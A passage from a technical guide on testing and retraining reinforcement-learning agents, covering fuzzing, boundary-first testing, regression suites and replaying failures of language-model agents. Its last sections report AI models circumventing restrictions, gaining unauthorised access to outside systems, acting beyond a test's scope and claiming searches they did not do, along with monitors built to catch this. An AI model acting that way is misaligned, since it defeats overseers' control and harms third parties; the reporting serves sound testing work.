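4. If the agent fails, record the failure.
5. If the agent passes, add the new scenario to the pool if it earned less reward than the original or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

If the pool holds three scenarios with sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, their chances of selection are 60%, 30% and 10%. This weighting is meant to favor scenarios where a small change makes a large difference to the agent.

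To judge whether a sequence of states s₀, s₁, … is unfamiliar, MDPFuzz computes

d = p(s₀) × Π p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t),

where the densities p come from two statistical models of the states seen so far. A low d means that the sequence is unusual. This part of the method, called coverage guidance, was meant to lead the search to new kinds of behaviour.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) checked whether coverage guidance helps. They compared MDPFuzz with a simpler fuzzer that keeps a passed scenario only if its reward is lower.

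Mazouni and colleagues first reran the original code, which had serious bugs. In a task where several agents move to landmarks, the pool stored the final state of each episode instead of the starting state, so many tests began when the episode was nearly over. In BipedalWalker, about one in five alterations changed nothing. After they fixed the bugs, the simpler fuzzer found more failures in all four original tasks except the driving simulator CARLA.

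They then reimplemented both fuzzers from the published description and tried them on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per run and random testing as a baseline. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in every task, including 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in CARLA. Computing coverage more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA, where the simulator is slow.

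Poor settings do not explain the result. Mazouni and colleagues tried 20 combinations of two settings for the statistical models, and none was clearly best. Changing the threshold for d from 0.01 to 1 also made little difference, because nearly all values of d were close to zero or enormous, as one would expect from a product of hundreds of factors. If each of 200 factors is 0.9, the product is less than a billionth, and if each is 1.1, it is about 190 million.

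Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. In the seventh, Lunar Lander, all three methods did equally well. The agent failed only about 0.5% of scenarios in that task. A check of four million evenly spaced scenarios showed that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, including one corner of the range, so a good search should have beaten random testing.

Testers who use fuzzing can therefore leave out coverage guidance. The simpler fuzzer still needs rewards that fall as the agent gets closer to failing, and it may find the same fault many times. In CARLA and the landmark task, random testing appeared to find more varied failures than either fuzzer, whose failures fell into a few clusters.

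### Boundary-first testing

Rewards are a poor guide to finding failures when an agent succeeds nearly everywhere, and they can even mislead. In Lunar Lander, Lin and colleagues found that the agent earned low rewards in the middle of the range of starting forces, although it passed there, while its failures lay towards a corner. A search for low rewards would therefore spend many of its tests in the middle.

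Their method, Prior Random Testing, needs no rewards. Its input is the permitted range of each setting and a judgement about which values are hard. It starts with one random test and then chooses each new test one setting at a time:

1. For each setting, find the value furthest from all earlier tests.
2. Fix the setting where this distance is greatest, relative to its range.
3. Keep only the earlier tests that are close to the new one in that setting.
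4. Repeat with the remaining settings.

Suppose a lander's sideways and vertical starting forces both range from 0 to 1, and the tests so far are at (0.1, 0.2), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.4). A new sideways force can be at most 0.5 away from the nearest one already tested, and it is that far away at 1. A new vertical force can be at most 0.25 away, so the method sets the sideways force first, to 1. The two tests with sideways forces closest to 1 have vertical forces of 0.4 and 0.9. The vertical force furthest from both is 0, so the next test goes at (1, 0), a corner of the range. The method also adds a random shift, usually too small to matter.

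Edges and corners come first because a point between two tests is at most half the gap away from the nearer one, while a point at the edge can be the full gap away from the nearest test. This order suits tasks where extreme values are hard. In other tasks, the tester can swap the edges and the middle. In Mountain Car, for example, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, so the hardest start should be at rest near the bottom of the valley.

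Lin and colleagues compared the method against random testing and four other methods: MDPFuzz, a fuzzer called CureFuzz that favours novelty, a generative model that proposes scenarios (G-Model), and an evolutionary search for varied behaviour (QD). Each agent failed fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the number of tests needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

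| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-first | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

Boundary-first testing needed the fewest tests in three of the four tasks. In the humanoid task, its lead over CureFuzz and QD could be due to chance, but its worst result was 1,461 tests, compared with 3,069 for random testing and nearly 8,000 for QD.

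MDPFuzz did best in Mountain Car, where low rewards surround the failures and lead a search towards them. The failures also lay to one side of the middle, so the judgement about which starts are hard was slightly wrong. But the figure of 96 leaves out 2,000 passing scenarios that MDPFuzz received before the test began. The agent fails about one random scenario in 1,800, so a tester who had to run 2,000 random scenarios first would have about a two-in-three chance of finding a failure among them.

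Fuzzing looks worse in these results than in those of Mazouni and colleagues, whose fuzzers beat random testing in Cart Pole, but the two studies measure different things. A fuzzer that has found one failure can quickly find many more nearby, which raises the total but does not help it find the first. The agents also differed, and in Lin and colleagues' Cart Pole task every pass earned the same reward, so reward could not guide the fuzzers toward failures.

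Because boundary-first testing does not use the results of earlier tests, a tester can prepare all the tests in advance and run them on many machines at once. Its main weakness is that it depends on where the tester sets the limits. Lin and colleagues changed the usual starting ranges in three of the four tasks. If a range extends beyond what the agent will meet in use, many failures at its edges may not matter.

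### States just before danger

All the methods so far change how an episode starts. A danger that appears late in an episode may be hard to reach this way, especially if the agent usually avoids it. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022) instead put the agent directly into a dangerous situation and let it take control from there.

These tests first need a solution to the task, which comes from a search program rather than the agent. In the video game Super Mario Bros., the program tries one action after another and backs up whenever Mario dies. If he falls into a pit, for example, the program backs up and tries other actions until a jump gets him across. The point just before the pit is a boundary state, where the right action still leads to safety but a wrong one can make death certain. Once Mario reaches the end of the level, the program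 stores the successful actions and the boundary states.

If the same action can have different results, the program has to repeat it. It needs 22 repetitions for a 90% chance of observing a result that occurs one time in ten. If 20 actions each have a dangerous result that rare, and the program repeats each action 22 times, the chance that all 20 results occur is about one in eight, so the program may miss some boundary states.

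Each test plays the stored actions up to a chosen point and then hands control to the agent. The test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. Tappler and colleagues used 40 steps and ran each test ten times, with three sets of tests:

| Test set | Where the agent takes over |
|---|---|
| Simple | At each boundary state |
| Interval | At each boundary state and at nearby points before and after it |
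| Action coverage | After every possible combination of the last k actions before the boundary state |

The action-coverage set grows quickly. With five possible actions and k = 2, it has 25 tests for each boundary state.

Tappler and colleagues tested three Mario agents, each trained for 80,000 episodes with different actions available. Every agent failed some tests in all three test sets. In the simple set, the agent with the most actions failed about 38% of the time, while one that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the time. The interval set also revealed failures at two boundary states that the simple set missed.

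The agent with the most actions did best at the early boundary states, which it had visited most often in training. A test that starts only at the beginning of a level would reach the later boundary states less often, because some runs would end first.

Agents that earned higher rewards usually had fewer failures, but among those trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest one earned the least reward. Someone choosing between checkpoints by reward alone could therefore pick a less safe one.

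Testers can also use the stored solution to find cases where an agent performs poorly without failing. Tappler and colleagues altered and recombined the solution to produce many routes, then let the agent take over partway along each one. They compared the agent's reward with the reward for following the rest of the route. When the agents took over early, only the well-trained agent with two actions did better than the generated routes.

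The failure percentages do not measure how often an agent would fail in use, because the agent might never enter these situations on its own. Some tests may also be impossible to pass. In the simple and interval sets, the stored solution shows that there is a way out, at least where chance has little effect. In the action-coverage set, the last few actions before the agent takes over may already have sent Mario into the pit. The tester should check such cases before counting them as failures.

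The method also works only if the search finds a solution. For Mario, the search took a few minutes on a laptop, partly because two actions are enough to complete most levels. Searching would be much harder for a humanoid with 17 joint motors, each of which can take any value in a range.

### Reusable test suites

A tester can also use scenarios that are difficult for other agents. Betten and colleagues build a test suite this way from scenarios generated by any method, including fuzzing. They score each scenario's difficulty as the share of agents that fail it, rank the scenarios by that score, and leave out any that every agent fails.

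The scenarios are sorted into a grid to keep the suite varied. One axis measures how much the situations the agents reach differ from one another, and the other measures how sure the agents are of their first action. Only the hardest scenario in each cell stays in the suite.

Betten and colleagues tested whether these cases also expose faults in agents that did not help to select them. They used four simplified Atari games, where an agent failed if its game ended within ten steps. They selected one suite from MDPFuzz's output using one agent and another using 15, then ran both suites on 20 other agents.

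| Game | Failure rate, cases selected with one agent | Failure rate, cases selected with 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | about 47% |
| Breakout | 24% | about 41% |
| Seaquest | 50% | 61% |
| Space Invaders | 88% | about 94% |

The suites exposed faults in the other agents, and selecting tests with 15 agents made the suites harder in every game. Even one agent's failures transferred fairly well to other agents. A developer without recorded failures could therefore start with those of another agent trained for the same task.

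Checking that scenarios are solvable also matters. In Space Invaders, only 38% of the scenarios in the single-agent suite were passed by at least one agent. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest were impossible, so some of the 88% may not reflect real faults.

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the highest possible difficulty score rises only from 0.80 with five agents to 0.90 with ten and 0.95 with 20. With only two agents, the suite may be no harder than one based on a single agent's failures.

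The grid usually made the suite more varied. In Space Invaders, with the grid, each case led to about 31 distinct observations, compared with 2.3 in a suite that kept only the 2,500 hardest scenarios. In Breakout, the simplest game, the grid slightly reduced variety.

All the agents in each game used the same training method and program, so their shared weaknesses are not surprising. An agent with a different design might pass the whole suite and fail elsewhere. The pass rate is also a poor measure of reliability in use, because the suite's cases were chosen for their difficulty.

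### Dividing 1,000 episodes

The following division is an untested illustration for a developer deciding whether to release the parking agent that Xu and colleagues studied. The log contains 132 failures, and the final agent fails about 1.4% of the logged scenarios. At 30 seconds per episode, the whole test takes a little over eight hours.

| Tests | Episodes | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded failures | 132 | about 53 |
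| Search guided by a failure predictor | 200 | up to 58 |
| Boundary-first tests | 68 | unknown |
| Random tests | 600 | about 8 |

Replay comes first because the agent is expected to fail about 40% of the recorded scenarios again, a far higher rate than random testing would give. If the parking simulator is deterministic, one run of each scenario is enough. For a humanoid, ten runs of each would take 1,320 episodes, more than the whole budget, so the developer would have to replay a sample.

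The two kinds of search share 268 episodes. Xu and colleagues' best method found 14.5 novel failures in 50 runs. At that rate, it would find 58 in 200, though it would probably slow down as it ran out of new places to look. The predictor learns only from logged episodes, so the 68 boundary-first tests guard against gaps in the log. They could start the car at the edges of the permitted area, in a nearly full car park.

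Random tests get the largest share, 600 of the 1,000 episodes, because only they can estimate the failure rate in use. If the agent passed all 600, the upper bound on that rate would be 0.5%. If it failed eight, the estimate would be 1.3%, with a 95% range of about 0.6% to 2.6%. Using all 1,000 episodes for random tests would lower the upper bound after no failures only to 0.3%, and the developer would miss most of the failures that replay and search could find.

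The developer must report the random tests separately. If the agent passes every boundary-first test, the expected failures total at most about 119 in 1,000 episodes, or 12%. That would be more than eight times the agent's actual failure rate, because most of the failures come from cases chosen to make it fail.

The share of episodes given to each method should change with the purpose of the test. Without a log, the 332 episodes for replay and predictor-guided search could go to boundary-first tests and cases from other agents. A developer who is still repairing the agent has less use for a precise failure rate and could move several hundred random episodes to search. The developer could do the same for an agent as reliable as the standing humanoid, which failed about once in 110,000 episodes, because 600 random tests would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding a failure.

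If the release requires 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 0.1% of the time, random testing would need 3,000 runs without a failure, so the budget will be too small however it is divided.

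## Retraining after a failure and maintaining the suite

When a test finds a failure, the developer usually retrains the agent. The result is a new version, which may have new faults. Take an invented parking failure with the goal at slot 20 and cars in slots 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19. The agent starts at the centre, facing the wrong way, and hits the car in slot 19 while turning round. The developer then has five things to do:

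1. Reproduce the crash, and check that the scenario is solvable.
2. Look for other failures with the same cause.
3. Retrain the agent on some of them and keep the others back.
4. Run the whole suite again, including scenarios that the old version passed.
5. Release the new version, retrain again or keep the old version.

The first step is to keep false failures out of the training data. *RefineDrive* (2026), a method for improving driving policies, reruns each planned trajectory in a simulator before adding any collision to its failure set. *WorkRover* (2026), a system for training agents on long tasks, first separates environment faults from agent mistakes. Without this check, a developer may train a good agent to work around a broken simulator.

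For the second step, *ProbeAgent* defines a failure mode as a description of a shared error, together with failures that support it and a separate set of failures that contrast with it. For example, "swings too wide when turning round" fits the crash into slot 19 but not a timeout at the wrong angle. "Parks badly" fits both, so it is too vague to guide a repair. *From Failures to Fixes* (2025) uses a language model to find such patterns in driving logs, such as late braking near junctions, and then retrieves stored scenarios that match them.

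### Retraining on the failure

More reinforcement learning on the failed scenario may have little effect. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) explains why for GRPO, a method used with language models that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt earns the same reward, the agent learns nothing from the comparison. In a group of eight attempts, an agent that succeeds once in 100 tries will fail all eight 92% of the time.

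Starting the agent shortly before the failure can make success more likely. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a paper on driving, corrects earlier decisions because the last moments before a crash may be too late to prevent it. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) starts its corrections from states the robot's policy reached, because a fresh demonstration may never include them.

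Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas in *AeroRSI* for a simulated drone that follows written instructions. They return to saved states before each failure and try several actions, some sampled from the policy and others, such as climbing, proposed by simple rules. After each action, the current policy flies the drone onward. They keep an action only if the drone gets safely past the original failure point, and does so again on a second flight. They then train the policy to imitate the actions they kept.

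After three rounds of retraining, the drone's success rate on 3,005 test routes had risen from 46.4% to 67.5%, and its collision rate had halved to 19.1%. When Wu and colleagues trained the policy on a rule-based avoidance action for every failure, without checking the action by flying on from it, the success rate fell by 6.6 points. The drone learns by imitation, not from rewards, so these results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

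### Why a retrained case is no longer an independent test

Before retraining, a pass on the slot 19 scenario would be evidence that the agent can turn round safely. Retraining adjusts the weights until the agent passes that scenario. After that, the agent will probably pass whether it has learned to turn round safely or has only learned what to do in this one layout.

Before retraining, the failures should be split into a repair set, which the agent trains on, and a held-out set, which it never sees. Each cluster of similar failures should stay within one set, because a near-copy of a training case is hardly a new test. This matters most for artificial cases. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) produces extra training data by shifting the robot or the objects in an observed failure while keeping the same type of failure. All such copies belong in the same set as the original.

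Suppose the developer has 160 failures that the old agent repeats on every rerun:

| | Clusters | Cases | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair part | 20 | 100 | 0% | 95% |
| Held-out part | 12 | 60 | 0% | 55% |

The 95% shows that the training worked on the cases it used, but not that the agent has overcome 95% of its weaknesses. The 55% is a better estimate of how far the repair carries over to failures the agent has not trained on. The 40-point gap is the part of the improvement that did not carry over. Neither figure is a pass rate in use, because the agent originally failed every case.

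The 55% is also imprecise. If the 60 cases were independent, the 95% range would be about 42% to 68%. If the cases in each cluster nearly always passed or failed together, the 60 cases would amount to about 12 independent results, and the range would widen to about 27% to 83%.

Other results would call for different responses:

| Repair part | Held-out part | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | The agent has learned a general skill |
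| 95% | 5% | The agent has learned only the training cases |
| 20% | 15% | The retraining was too short or gave the agent too little to learn from |

If the old agent had passed 30% of the held-out part when rerun, the improvement there would be 25 points and not 55.

Wu and colleagues took failures for which only a rule-based action had worked and checked whether the policy could now produce a working action itself. After one round of retraining, it could do so in 62% of these failures, up from 11%. In 42 such failures from groups of routes kept out of training, the figure rose from 14% to 58%, so the improvement carried over almost completely to those routes.

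After three rounds, success rose by 27 points on routes in familiar environments but by only 9 points in unfamiliar ones. The held-out scenarios should therefore differ from the ones used for repair in the ways that real use will. For example, if the agent will work in new car parks, the developer should hold out whole layouts.

A held-out part also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose five retrained agents all have a true pass rate of 55%. On 60 independent cases, the best of the five will score about 62% on average, by luck alone. The developer can keep a small final set for one use before release, then move it to the repair part and collect new failures to replace it.

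### Catastrophic forgetting

Updates for new cases can overwrite what the agent had learned about old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The two-weight steering policy from earlier showed it on a small scale, when an update that fixed scenario B broke scenario A. Alternating between the two scenarios repairs the damage:

| Update on | w₁ | w₂ | Scenario A (target 1) | Scenario B (target 2) |
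|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.50, fail | 2.00, pass |
| A | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25, fail | 1.75, fail |
| B | 1.375 | 0.625 | 1.38, fail | 2.00, pass |
| A | 1.1875 | 0.625 | 1.19, pass | 1.81, pass |

Developers use the same remedy on real agents by mixing old experience into the new training data. *RoboCoEvo* keeps the data from all earlier rounds. Wu and colleagues add states from successful flights and train the policy to keep acting in them as it already does. Without these states, success after the first round was almost the same (57.5% against 57.6%), but collisions rose from 29.5% to 32.0%. The policy also began to turn more often in general, apparently because many of the repairs were turns. Wu and colleagues say success rates can vary by two percentage points between identical tests, and the rise in collisions is only slightly larger than that.

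Another approach keeps the new policy close to the old one. *RADIUM* (2024) searches for new weights θ with a probability proportional to

p₀(θ; θ₀) · exp(−(1/n) Σ max(0, J(θ, φ_i) − J*)).

The first factor favours weights near the original θ₀. The second penalises any policy whose cost J on a predicted failure φ_i exceeds an acceptable level J*. Even small changes in the weights can change the agent's behaviour in a narrow situation, so the old cases still need to be tested.

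An older definition of policy repair does not account for forgetting. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) pairs the agent with a safety controller that overrides dangerous actions, and defines a repaired policy as one that rarely needs overriding. By that measure alone, a car that never moved would score perfectly, because the measure does not include whether the agent can still do its task.

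### Continued training in changed environments

In *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2022) measured forgetting directly. They trained agents on four simple control tasks with three common training methods, PPO, SAC and DQN. They then changed the physics, for example by lengthening the pole in Cart Pole, and continued training for up to half the original training time. They did this three times for each change.

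An agent counted as having adapted if its average reward came within 20% of the original level in most of the runs. The adaptation frontier separates the changes an agent can adapt to from those it cannot. To find it, the tool makes the environment harder in large steps until adaptation fails. It then repeatedly halves the gap between a change the agent adapted to and one it did not, until the gap is small. In an example with a heavier cart, the agent adapts to a pole mass of 2.05 but not to one of 4.

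To measure the loss of earlier abilities, Biagiola and Tonella reran each adapted agent in its original environment and counted a regression if its average reward had dropped by more than 5%. The table covers the case where two physical settings varied, and gives the share of successful adaptations after which most of the agents still performed well in the original environment.

| Task | PPO | SAC | DQN |
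|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 95% | 86% | 76% |
| Pendulum | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| Mountain Car | 55% | 82% | 80% |
| Acrobot | 100% | 93% | 100% |

(They call this share the anti-regression volume. One summary in the paper links more regressions to a higher value, but it should be a lower one.)

In Mountain Car, PPO adapted to the widest range of changes and forgot the most. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that SAC and DQN forgot less because they store earlier experience and train on it again, while PPO does not. But PPO forgot the least in Cart Pole, so stored experience can't be the whole explanation.

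Average reward is a coarse measure of forgetting. An agent that used to score the maximum of 500 in Cart Pole could drop the pole almost at once in 4% of episodes and still be within the 5% allowance. The study also inferred many results instead of measuring them. With two settings, the tool skipped between 43% and 89% of the training sessions. If an agent had adapted to a harder environment, the tool recorded it as able to adapt to an easier one too, and copied the regression result. But DQN's results in Cart Pole include an isolated patch of forgetting among changes that caused none, so a milder change is not always safer.

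Their preparation is worth copying. Before changing anything, they continued training in the original environment ten times and checked that the agents did not get worse. For PPO, they had to reduce the limit on how far each update can change the policy. If an agent gets worse in this control, the training settings are at fault, not the new cases.

### Counting repairs and regressions

Few retraining studies count repairs and regressions separately. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) is an exception, reporting 93 repairs and 20 regressions in 658 hard driving scenes, a net gain of 73. The study groups these scenes by how the policy initially failed them, so a regression is presumably a scene that a later version had passed but the retrained policy failed. The count does not cover ordinary driving, where the policy had more successes that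 could regress.

Regression counts also need a control run. Wu and colleagues compared their drone with a rival policy trained from the same starting point, and their drone failed 330 routes on which the rival succeeded. But when one policy flies all the routes twice, about a quarter of the outcomes change. That is about 750 changes, or 375 in each direction, so chance alone could account for all 330.

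*FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot arm learn from a failure immediately. After a failed attempt, the arm returns to its starting pose and the objects stay where they are. The method identifies the actions that seem to have caused the failure and pairs them with more promising alternatives. It then updates the policy for a few seconds, and the arm tries again, up to five attempts in all. Successful recoveries can later be added to the training data.

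| Simulated tasks | One attempt | Retries without learning | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill and RoboSuite | 47.0% | 59.1% | 63.4% |
| RoboMimic | 52.2% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

FAR raised success by an average of 17.6 points, but about 12 of those came from the extra attempts alone. A replay should count only the first attempt, because later attempts start from a scene that the first has disturbed and so test a different scenario.

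Hao and colleagues report overall success rates and do not count regressions separately, but some of their results show how an update can harm a policy. When they trained the policy only to avoid failed actions, without showing it better ones, average success in six test settings fell from 74.9% to 61.3%, below the 68.3% reached by retries without any learning. Too many update steps also lowered success, possibly because the policy overfitted to the latest failure.

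### Which passing scenarios to add

To catch true regressions, the suite also needs scenarios that the old agent passed. Three kinds are useful:

- Near misses, such as a humanoid that stayed up with a margin of 0.04. A small change in the policy is most likely to tip these into failure.
- Scenarios close to the repaired failures. For the slot 19 crash, these include the same layout with the car facing the right way, or with slot 19 empty.
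- A random sample of everything else. The extra turns in Wu and colleagues' drone affected its flight in general, and tests near the repaired failures could have missed that.

The random sample must be large enough to detect a small loss. Suppose scenarios like the stored failures make up 2% of use, and the old agent failed all of them. If the retrained agent passes 55% of held-out scenarios of this kind, the overall failure rate falls from 2% to 0.9%. Breaking 1.1% of the other scenarios would cancel that gain. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a loss of that size, the tester needs about 270 random scenarios that the old agent passed.

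A scenario the agent passes should join the suite only after the agent has passed it several times. Otherwise the selection effect works in reverse, and an unchanged agent appears to get worse. For example, if a drone succeeds on half its routes and a quarter of all outcomes change on a second flight, it will fail one in four of the routes it passed the first time.

Pass-or-fail results can also hide changes in how the agent succeeds. The typical peak height of Wu and colleagues' drone rose from 10 to 36 metres over the three rounds because many repairs involved climbing over obstacles. With a height limit of 15 metres, the drone kept about four-fifths of its improvement. A developer whose drone has to stay low would need the failure rule to count exceeding such a limit as a failure.

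### The decision

Suppose the retrained parking agent passes the slot 19 scenario, 95% of the repair part and 55% of the held-out part. It also fails 3 of 300 random scenarios that the old agent reliably passed, or 1% (95% range 0.2% to 2.9%). The retraining has then barely lowered the estimated overall failure rate, from 2% to about 1.9%.

The developer should keep the old version in use for now, add the three regressions to the suite and retrain with more of the old experience. A paired comparison can then show whether the retrained version is better than the old one.

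The next retraining attempt also needs newly collected failures. On routes that Wu and colleagues' drone failed both before and after the first round, the two failure points were typically 40 metres apart, compared with 13 metres between two flights by the same policy. Training again on the old repairs raised the success rate to 60.3%, while collecting new ones raised it to 66.0%. Over three rounds, collisions fell, but timeouts rose from 1.2% to 6.8% of routes.

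### Keeping the suite up to date

These rules stop the suite from growing without limit or filling up with outdated results:

- **Adding:** Add every confirmed failure from testing or use, along with a few passing scenarios close to it. Record whether it belongs to the repair part or the held-out part.
- **Merging:** Merge two cases only if they show the same error and have passed or failed together in several versions. Keep the spare case in storage in case they later differ.
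- **Retiring:** Move a case to an occasional run, say every tenth version, once it has passed many versions by a wide margin and its cluster has another active case. Keep dangerous cases in every run. Remove impossible cases at once.
- **Re-labelling:** Rerun the active cases on every new version, and store the number of runs and failures with the version number. Never overwrite the old result, because a regression is visible only against it.

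Labels can go out of date after a single round of training. Wu and colleagues returned to states where their drone's original policy had taken an action that led to a failure. When that policy repeated the action and flew on, it got through 27% of the time. Later policies got through 57% to 67% of the time after the same action.

Changes to the test environment can invalidate results even if the agent stays the same:

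| Change | What it invalidates | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator physics | Outcomes, margins and stored solutions | Rerun the old and new agents, and recheck solvability |
| Rule for failure | Pass-or-fail labels | Rescore the recorded episodes |
| Training reward | Any label or margin calculated from reward | Recalculate those, and keep the rest |
| Range of scenarios in use | The relevance of cases outside the range | Mark them as outside intended use |

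Rescoring works only if the recordings contain enough information. If a new rule requires a robot to stay upright for 2,000 steps and the old episodes stopped after 300, the tester has to rerun them.

For such changes, *WorkRover* records which versions a fault affects, replays the repaired environment with the same agents and random seeds, and then confirms the result with new seeds. When only the scoring program changes, every candidate program scores the same recorded evidence, and the new program must still reject known failures and accept valid alternative solutions. For the parking agent, the scoring program would have to reject the original slot 19 crash and accept any safe route into slot 20, including routes the reference solution does not use.

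## Replaying past failures of language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a model such as GPT-5.4 or Claude to choose its actions. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, but the failures in this section come from tests and real use rather than training logs.

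A parking scenario fits into 24 numbers. For a language-model agent, the scenario includes everything that can affect its next action:

- the instructions from the developer and the user
- the conversation so far, with the agent's earlier actions and their results
- the tools it can call and its permissions
- the files it can read or change
- the state of outside systems, such as websites and databases.

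A log can store the first three exactly. The tester also needs a snapshot of the files from the time of the failure. Outside systems have often changed by the time of the replay, and the tester usually can't change them back.

### Three forms of replay

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space and tells it to leave shared folders alone. The agent removes the obvious files, still needs more space and deletes a shared folder at step 40. A tester can replay this invented failure in three ways:

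| Form | What the tester does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | Restores the starting state and repeats the request | The agent may take another route and never face the same choice |
| Continuation | Restores the state after step 39 and lets the new agent go on | Whether the new agent would ever get into that situation |
| Synthetic variant | Builds a similar task, for example with a shared database | Whether the agent still fails the original case |

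Continuation takes far fewer runs than whole-task replay when the dangerous situation is rare. If the agent gets into it in 5% of runs and then deletes the folder 40% of the time, a whole-task replay fails 2% of the time. The tester needs 149 whole-task replays for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only six continuations. However, if retraining has taught the agent to avoid the situation, only whole-task replay will show the improvement.

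### Past failures as a forecast

Challenging Prompts is OpenAI's set of real conversations to which its earlier models responded badly. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI says that it deliberately made these tests difficult and that their error rates do not represent average use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared this set with a random sample of conversations. They cut each sampled conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next response, which a GPT-5 model then graded. They call this method deployment simulation, and it is the counterpart of random testing.

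The random sample was better than the past failures at predicting whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common after a release. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample gave the right direction 12 times and the past failures 7 times.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from those numbers, because the methods differed on only five comparisons. All five favoured the random sample, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 16. Three of the five concerned extremist content, for which every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the challenging prompts, so those prompts could not show whether one version was better or worse than another.

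The results for hateful content show another problem:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on challenging prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Failures per 100,000 responses in use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

The challenging prompts correctly indicated the direction of change for each release. Over all three releases, however, they suggested that GPT-5.4 produces hateful content half as often as GPT-5, while in actual use it did so more than three times as often. Changes in what users asked may explain some of that increase.

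OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a study of about 1.3 million conversations, in which the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Overall, it was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Its forecasts were closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories overall, but in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially.

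A random sample can also reveal failures that no earlier model had shown. One appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues found afterwards that their simulation would have exposed this failure before the release.

All these figures are OpenAI's own. The comparison with past failures covers only disallowed content in chat, so it does not establish how well past failures predict harmful actions by agents.

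### OpenAI's replay after a pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a replay of agents' actions. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods got round restrictions that earlier models had accepted. In one case it spent an hour looking for a way past a restriction, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and the company paused access.

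OpenAI then used the observed failures to write new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. To check the monitor, it replayed "a small set" of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

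The post does not give the number of environments, runs or unwanted actions. OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat the action every time, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. A run in which the model never attempts a forbidden action does not test the monitor, so the useful figure would be the share of attempts that the monitor caught.

The severity ratings also need care. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out first. A tester who rates what the agent tried to do as well as what happened might rate this action as more severe.

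OpenAI also reports, again without figures, that doing better on the tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in use. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so replaying a synthetic variant that takes ten steps could miss a failure that appears only after several hours.

### Anthropic's incidents and later tests

A developer has to find an agent's past failures before it can replay them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth.

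Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Claude could still have missed misconduct that it does not recognise.

In all four cases, the tester told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. With the error fixed, the agent can no longer repeat the failure, so a rerun without the failure would not show that the agent had improved. A useful replay would have to tell the agent the same thing and give it a convincing imitation of the internet.

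Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a different test, which the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with internet access deliberately switched on. Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. The institute reported the incident in August, and Anthropic's assessment and an independent report were published together in October.

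Nine failures in 43 runs is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. At that rate, an unchanged model would pass a single rerun about four times in five, and a tester would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests, so a later model would not face quite the same scenario.

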